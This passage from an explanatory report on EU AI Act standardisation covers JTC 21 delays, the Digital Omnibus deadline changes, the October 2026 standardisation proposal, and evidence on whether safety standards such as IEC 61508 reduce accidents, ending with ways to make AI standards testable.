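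This standard may not arrive in time. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) dates the enquiry draft to May 2026. The quality management standard took about a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in spring 2027. At the average pace, drafting alone would last until about May 2027 and citation would follow in 2028, after the first high-risk duties apply.

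The accelerated procedure could reduce the delay, but companies could then have to follow a first edition with faults the committee already knows about. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, CEN and CENELEC will leave the comments for the next version, which JTC 21 is to start immediately after publication.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines

Duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting them after a transition period, which would begin once standards and similar technical rules were available. The plan also set a latest start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry.

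The European Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The Council adopted the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that it came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It changed the dates as follows:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
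| AI in products with their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

For the listed uses, lawmakers made the Commission's final date the only date. Companies know when to be ready, and nobody can gain more time by delaying a committee. However, the duties will start on that date even if the standards are still missing.

Late standards were a major reason for the delay, but not the only one. In the recitals, lawmakers mention them first, then the late appointment of national authorities and the lack of arrangements for checking products. They expected these problems to raise costs too much to justify the original date. When there is no suitable standard, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, and following them also gives a presumption of conformity, but these were not ready in time either.

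Some critics wanted more than a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed its requirements. If the requirements are too demanding, a standard that explains them better will not solve the problem. Supporters of a lighter Act and people worried about missing standards could both favour a postponement, so it is hard to say how much each concern contributed to the delay.

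The delay also lets more products avoid the requirements. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption resembles the American grandfather clause for process plants, but it may help AI companies less than it helped plant owners, because many AI companies change their products often.

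The Omnibus moves most AI requirements for machines out of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law, where the Commission must add equivalent rules that apply by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the general ones written for the AI Act. Those would fill the gap, as IEC 61508 did for some car projects before ISO 26262 existed.

The duties for frontier models were not postponed. They did not depend on harmonised standards, and the code of practice was ready before they began to apply. This suggests a code can keep a law on schedule, although companies that follow it get less legal protection than they would from following a harmonised standard.

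Even the new dates may be tight. If the Commission cites the risk management standard in spring 2027, providers of recruitment and credit systems will have about seven months to apply it. Machine builders had more than two and a half years to prepare for the end of EN 954-1, and many were still not ready.

### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission proposed a new standardisation law in October 2026. It wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main changes:

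- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests
- clearer rules on using common specifications as a fallback
- more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, subject to conditions
- interim documents that companies could use to support a claim of conformity while the full standard is still in development
- contributions from other standards organisations when the need is urgent or highly specialised.

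CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, written before the proposal, breaks down the present average of 6.1 years:

| Stage | Average time in 2024 | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | 1.7 years | Commission |
| Drafting | 3.1 years for a European text; 4.4 years for one based on ISO or IEC work | CEN and CENELEC, with checks by the Commission's consultants |
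| Submission and citation | 1.2 years | Mostly the Commission |

CEN and CENELEC conclude that they are responsible for only about half of the time. They have an interest in sharing the blame, but on these figures, stricter deadlines for committees would not be enough. If drafting still took 3.1 years, a four-year total would leave 0.9 years for the other two stages, which now take 2.9. The Commission would also have to speed up its work. Its part of the citation stage already fell from 0.9 years to 0.7 in 2026.

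Harmonised standards that started from an international text took 1.3 years longer to draft than European ones, which is evidence against the common idea that starting from such a text saves time. CEN and CENELEC blame the extra checks that harmonised standards go through. Committees may also have needed time to adapt texts not written for EU law, as JTC 21 would have had to do with ISO/IEC 42001.

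Supporters think the current system no longer suits software. Adach, writing for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, argues that the system has adapted too little to fast-moving technologies and that open-source communities would benefit from easier access to the process. For frontier AI, the provisions on outside texts may be the most useful part. If an AI safety institute wrote a good method for testing dangerous capabilities, a European committee might be able to use it instead of writing its own from scratch.

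Small companies are more doubtful. In a press release published by EUbusiness as *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the association SMEunited warned that the proposal could reduce their role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation welcomed the aims in December but called for stronger representation. The Commission says its proposal would strengthen the duty to involve small companies, civil society and academics. But a small company may struggle to find time to comment on a draft if the committee is rushing to meet a deadline.

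In 2025, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned in *Common Specifications* that extending common specifications to more laws before the general reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It also pointed to an unresolved copyright question. The Commission will probably want to reuse parts of existing standards, but standards bodies earn money by selling those texts. The common specifications for high-risk AI were also late, so it is not clear that the Commission can write technical rules much faster than a standards committee.

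The proposal is not yet law, so it may come too late for most of JTC 21's current drafts. It could matter more for a future standard on frontier models. If the Commission requested one in January 2027, and drafting and citation took the average time, the standard would be cited in the Official Journal in about spring 2031.

### Can standards keep up with frontier models?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months before the Commission made its original request. Developers have replaced their leading models several times since then, while JTC 21 has produced one cited standard. A developer that releases a new model every six months would release eight during a four-year standards project.

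Revisions are slower still. The second edition of ISO 26262 came seven years after the first, and the third edition of IEC 61508 will come about 17 years after the second. The gap between the first and second editions of IEC 62304 will be even longer.

But a standard does not have to change with every model. As with the lifecycle in IEC 61508, the general process could stay much the same for decades. Particular tests, capability thresholds and safeguards would go out of date quickly, so the remedies are all meant to make those parts easier to replace.

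One option is to publish a short technical specification before the full standard. Carmakers did this for accidents that happen without a malfunction, and had a usable text more than three years before ISO 21448. They also marked their AI specification, ISO/PAS 8800, for revision 14 months after it came out. But specifications are not always quick to produce. SC 42 was still developing the TS 22440 series in July 2026, three years after it was proposed. A specification also gives no presumption of conformity at present, though the Commission's plan for interim documents might change that.

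Another option is to keep a stable core and put the details in annexes that the committee can replace separately. For the misuse filter, the core could require a developer to measure how much effort a skilled team needs to get past it. An annex would describe the current way to run that test, and a small group could update it every year. This fits the history of IEC 61508 well, but not the EU's procedure. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so a new annex would probably need a new citation. If that took 0.7 years, the 2026 average, an annual update would spend more than eight of its twelve months waiting for legal effect. The group might also change how strict the standard is while appearing to change only the technical details.

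Codes of practice are the quickest of the three to write. The EU's code appeared less than a year after the AI Act entered into force, and revisions do not have to go through 34 national standards bodies. Codes also suit a subject on which experts still disagree, because a mistake does less damage in a text that is easy to correct. The main drawback is that a company can decline to sign. It must still obey the Act, but the Commission then has to judge the company's own methods case by case, which takes expertise that a standard would have put in writing.

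## Is there evidence that following the standards prevents harm?

A standard can be well drafted, backed by law and ready on time, and still not make anyone safer. No published study seems to show whether following IEC 61508 or its relatives reduces a company's accidents. Most of the evidence is about how control systems go wrong, and some comes from a different kind of safety standard. This evidence supports the general approach of IEC 61508 fairly well, but is little help in judging whether any particular requirement works.

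### What would count as evidence

The most obvious test, comparing accidents before and after an industry adopts a standard, is hard to interpret because other things change too. For example, process plants were replacing relays with computers at about the time IEC 61508 appeared, so a change in accidents could have come from the computers or the standard.

Researchers could instead compare companies that follow the standard with companies that don't. But serious accidents are so rare that even a large comparison could be inconclusive. Suppose 1,000 reactors follow the standard and just meet the earlier example's target of one accident in 10,000 years, while 1,000 others have accidents twice as often. Over 20 years, we would expect two accidents in the first group and four in the second. Even if the standard made no difference, at least four of six accidents would fall in the second group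 about a third of the time by chance. Researchers would also need to know which reactors actually complied, and companies rarely release those records because competitors or people suing them could use the information.

Experiments on particular methods are more practical. A researcher can plant mistakes in a program, ask some reviewers to use a recommended technique and others not to, and count the mistakes each group finds. This can show whether the technique causes reviewers to find more mistakes. But volunteers have little time, so the program has to be small, and students are much easier to recruit than working engineers.

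### NASA's "unplanned experiment"

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center organised a workshop in 2014 on how to tell whether software safety standards work. Their paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* describes the discussion and earlier attempts to answer the question. They found "little compelling evidence of the overall efficacy of these standards", including IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the aircraft software standard DO-178C. Companies and regulators who rely on these standards are therefore running an experiment, but they may never learn whether the standards work because nobody is collecting the right data.

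Graydon and Holloway are not convinced by the usual argument for standards, which is that industries with standards, especially aviation, have good safety records. Careful developers might produce safe software and also comply with standards, without the standards causing the safety. Nobody has properly measured the correlation, partly because assessors differ in how strictly they apply the same text. And a standard that worked for older aircraft might not work for more complex or autonomous ones.

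There isn't even an agreed definition of "work". Workshop participants suggested that a standard might:

- limit how uncertain people are about whether a system is safe
- prevent or catch particular mistakes that have caused trouble before
- make developers more competent, or keep incompetent ones out
- give certifiers a way to insist on safer designs.

These need different studies. To test the second, researchers could check whether a known fault, such as software responding too late, becomes less common after a new edition of a standard addresses it. To test the fourth, they would need to study what certifiers do with their power, and the exact wording of the requirements might hardly matter.

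Some of the proposed studies test conditions that a standard must meet in order to work. One would test whether assessors interpret the same requirement in the same way. Another would test whether assessors have the skills to judge safety arguments. A third would use bug and accident reports to find out whether software built to higher integrity levels has fewer dangerous faults, which bears directly on the dispute over SILs for software. These studies can reveal that a standard is failing, but good results would not prove that it works.

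### Requirements that nobody can check

Researchers cannot study the effects of compliance if assessors cannot tell who has complied. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, came across more than 250 software standards and found no evidence that any was effective by their criteria. They were more worried that most were written in a way that made it impossible to find out whether they were effective.

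Their main example is a draft of IEC 61508, which they considered more objective than most. It required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", but one assessor might find a program readable and another might not. Fenton and Neil suggest four ways to make just the first of these checkable:

1. The developer writes a report explaining why each part of the program is readable.
2. The report also explains how each variable is named after the real thing it represents.
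3. The program has at least one commented line for every four without comments, and no part is longer than 1,000 lines.
4. An independent reviewer with a computer science degree and five years of technical editing spends at least three hours on each part and rates it 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4.

An assessor can check all of these, though the fourth still depends on the reviewer's opinion. But a checkable requirement isn't necessarily useful. For example, a developer could satisfy the third version by writing hundreds of pointless comments.

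Fenton and Neil contrast software standards with the British standard for pushchairs. All 28 of its requirements are about the pushchair itself, and a tester can check every one objectively. A British defence standard for safety-critical software had 115 requirements, of which 88 were about the development process and none about how reliable or safe the finished software was in use. One reason is that "software" covers so many products. Fenton and Neil compare a general software standard to a single standard for trains, cars, bicycles and ships, which could specify very little about what a good vehicle is like. A single standard for general-purpose AI models would probably have the same problem, since each model is already many products.

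### The 34 incidents in *Out of control*

The best-known evidence for the lifecycle approach is HSE's analysis of 34 control system failures. The booklet describes 12 of them in detail, including fatal crushing, a microwave injury and a drilling rig that began to list, and summarises the other 22. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the share of primary causes in each phase, from which the number of incidents follows:

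| Phase | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A standard that covered only design and programming would have addressed about one in seven of these failures. That is a good reason to cover every phase, including modifications, as the safety lifecycle does.

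As Brazendale warned, the sample is small. Even if it were random, the true share attributed to specification could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. More importantly, the incidents predate IEC 61508, so they cannot show whether following it would have helped. According to the booklet, straightforward precautions could have prevented them, but precautions are easier to identify after an accident. In the batch reactor incident Wilson and Black described, the designers missed the problem even though they had carried out a hazard analysis.

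The incident analysis dates from 1995 and has not been updated. The second edition of HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept it because HSE considered the findings still valid. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) calls the booklet one of the most cited publications on functional safety, which suggests that little better data has appeared in three decades.

HSE did try to connect later incidents to the standard. In *Using Software Development Standards to Analyse Accidents*, Johnson and Bowell developed a method for tracing the causes of an incident to clauses of IEC 61508. They apply it to the death of a mechanic who was repairing a machine that prepares gravel. A circuit breaker had cut the power, and the mechanic went back to work inside the machine with its switches still on. When an electrician reset the breaker, the machine restarted automatically, which a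 change to its controller's program about three months earlier had made possible. Johnson and Bowell trace the restart to the clauses on risk assessment and on analysing the effects of modifications, and they trace other causes to the clauses on maintenance and safety management.

With enough cases, this method could show which clauses companies break most often before accidents. But few companies investigate in enough detail. One that Johnson and Bowell visited had 750 incidents a year, looked closely at six, and investigated the control system in one. Johnson and Bowell also acknowledge that an incident can happen when a company has met every requirement, and that their checklist had no category for this. Without one, investigators will tend to blame the company even when the standard is at fault.

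### Evidence from neighbouring standards

There is better evidence on OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety. It doesn't cover how to build a control system, but it resembles the safety management part of IEC 61508 and specifies procedures rather than results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel wrote in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024) that it was largely unknown whether certified companies were safer. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes how they combined confidential records from some of the largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

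Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that the Harvard study found certification attracts organisations that are already safer. Bureau Veritas also takes the study to show that the systems themselves improve safety, though it sells certification and has an interest in that reading. The first finding matters for every standard in this history, because a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would make certification look more effective than it is.

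*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed in the United States. Safety improved by more than expected after certification, and the gains were larger where operations were more complex and problems could spread quickly. That is encouraging for complex technology, although companies that seek certification may be making other safety improvements at the same time. Results from six Iranian companies were less favourable. Injuries were not clearly lower in certified years, and only one of the three certified companies improved after certification.

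So standards for safety management can probably help, but not reliably. The same may not be true of functional safety standards, and the machinery sector shows how little anyone has checked. Almost 20 years after EN 954-1 came out, a writer in Manufacturing AUTOMATION complained that nobody knew whether it had reduced injuries. A 2012 study by the German machine tool builders' association found that most injuries to users happened during troubleshooting or repair, when someone had bypassed the safety system or it was switched off. This could mean that the safety systems work well in normal use, or that they are so inconvenient during repairs that technicians turn them off.

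### The case for the standards anyway

Defenders of the standards can reasonably reply that accident rates are too demanding a test. Few engineering practices have been tested in controlled trials, and some benefits of a standard are easier to see than a fall in accidents.

Standards give buyers and suppliers a common language. Johnson and Bowell found that standards were companies' main technical influence over their contractors, and that many companies had dropped their own standards and referred to international ones such as IEC 61508 instead.

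Standards can also spread competence, because engineers who have to meet a requirement usually need to learn its purpose. Standards also make omissions less likely. For example, if a company doesn't track which version of a program it tested, its test results may not apply to the version it installs, and a standard can make sure that somebody remembers to track it. Written records then let an assessor or accident investigator see who made a decision and why. Scania found that it had never documented its fuel gauge so rigorously, which is a small example of a standard changing what a company does.

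These benefits are plausible, and even Fenton and Neil did not question the general importance of standards. However, several participants at the NASA workshop thought the best teams would still build safe software without the standards. If they are right, the standards mostly help weaker teams, which are also the most likely to treat the requirements as paperwork. None of these arguments shows that a particular requirement is worth its cost.

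### How to make an AI standard testable

AI committees could avoid some of these problems by planning the evaluation before companies adopt the standard. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) describes how to do this. NIST, the US standards agency, published the report but does not necessarily share its views. Lane's proposal, which draws on the evaluation of social programmes, is to state what the standard is supposed to change, collect data before it takes effect, and estimate what would have happened without it. Lane found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals.

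Graydon and Holloway similarly want committees to define what success would mean for the standards they write. For a standard on filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, a committee might say that following it should increase the time a skilled outside team needs to get a dangerous answer. Researchers could measure that time without waiting for an attack.

**Recording incidents against requirements** would extend HSE's method to AI. Each report would list which requirements the developer had met and which it had not, and note whether the incident happened despite full compliance. These questions would fit well in the framework for reporting AI incidents that SC 42 is already working on. The reports should include near misses, because they will be much more common than serious accidents.

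**Publishing conformity results** would let researchers see whether better compliance is associated with better outcomes. Fenton and Neil propose dividing a large standard into "ministandards", each with one purpose, and measuring the benefits, cost and degree of compliance for each. Assessors would have to report results for each requirement, since a certificate shows only that a company passed. Companies will worry about confidentiality, so Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted broker that would collect the data and remove names before passing it to researchers. This would be harder for frontier AI because there are so few developers that researchers could often guess which one the data described, and because some details could help attackers.

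**Staged adoption** would give researchers a comparison group. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check drug doses. Half of them, chosen by lot, adopt a new standard this year and the rest adopt it next year. The figures below are invented and show missed errors per 10,000 checks:

| | Before | After one year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopt first | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Hospitals that adopt later | 18 | 15 | −3 |

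The second group improved without the standard, perhaps because the models got better, so the standard's effect is about 8 − 3 = 5 fewer missed errors. Lane recommends this method, called difference in differences, partly because companies that volunteer for a standard may differ from those that do not. Choosing the hospitals at random addresses that problem more directly.

The EU's new timetable unintentionally creates a rough version of staged adoption, because the AI Act's duties will apply to uses such as recruitment eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products. The two groups are too different for a clean comparison, but regulators could still learn something if they started collecting data on both now. If they wait until the duties apply, they will have no earlier data for comparison.

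There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups, as the hospitals were. A committee could instead stage adoption among the businesses that use the models, or test one requirement at a time. For example, it could plant hidden flaws in several copies of a model and see whether auditors who follow the standard find more than auditors who use their own methods.
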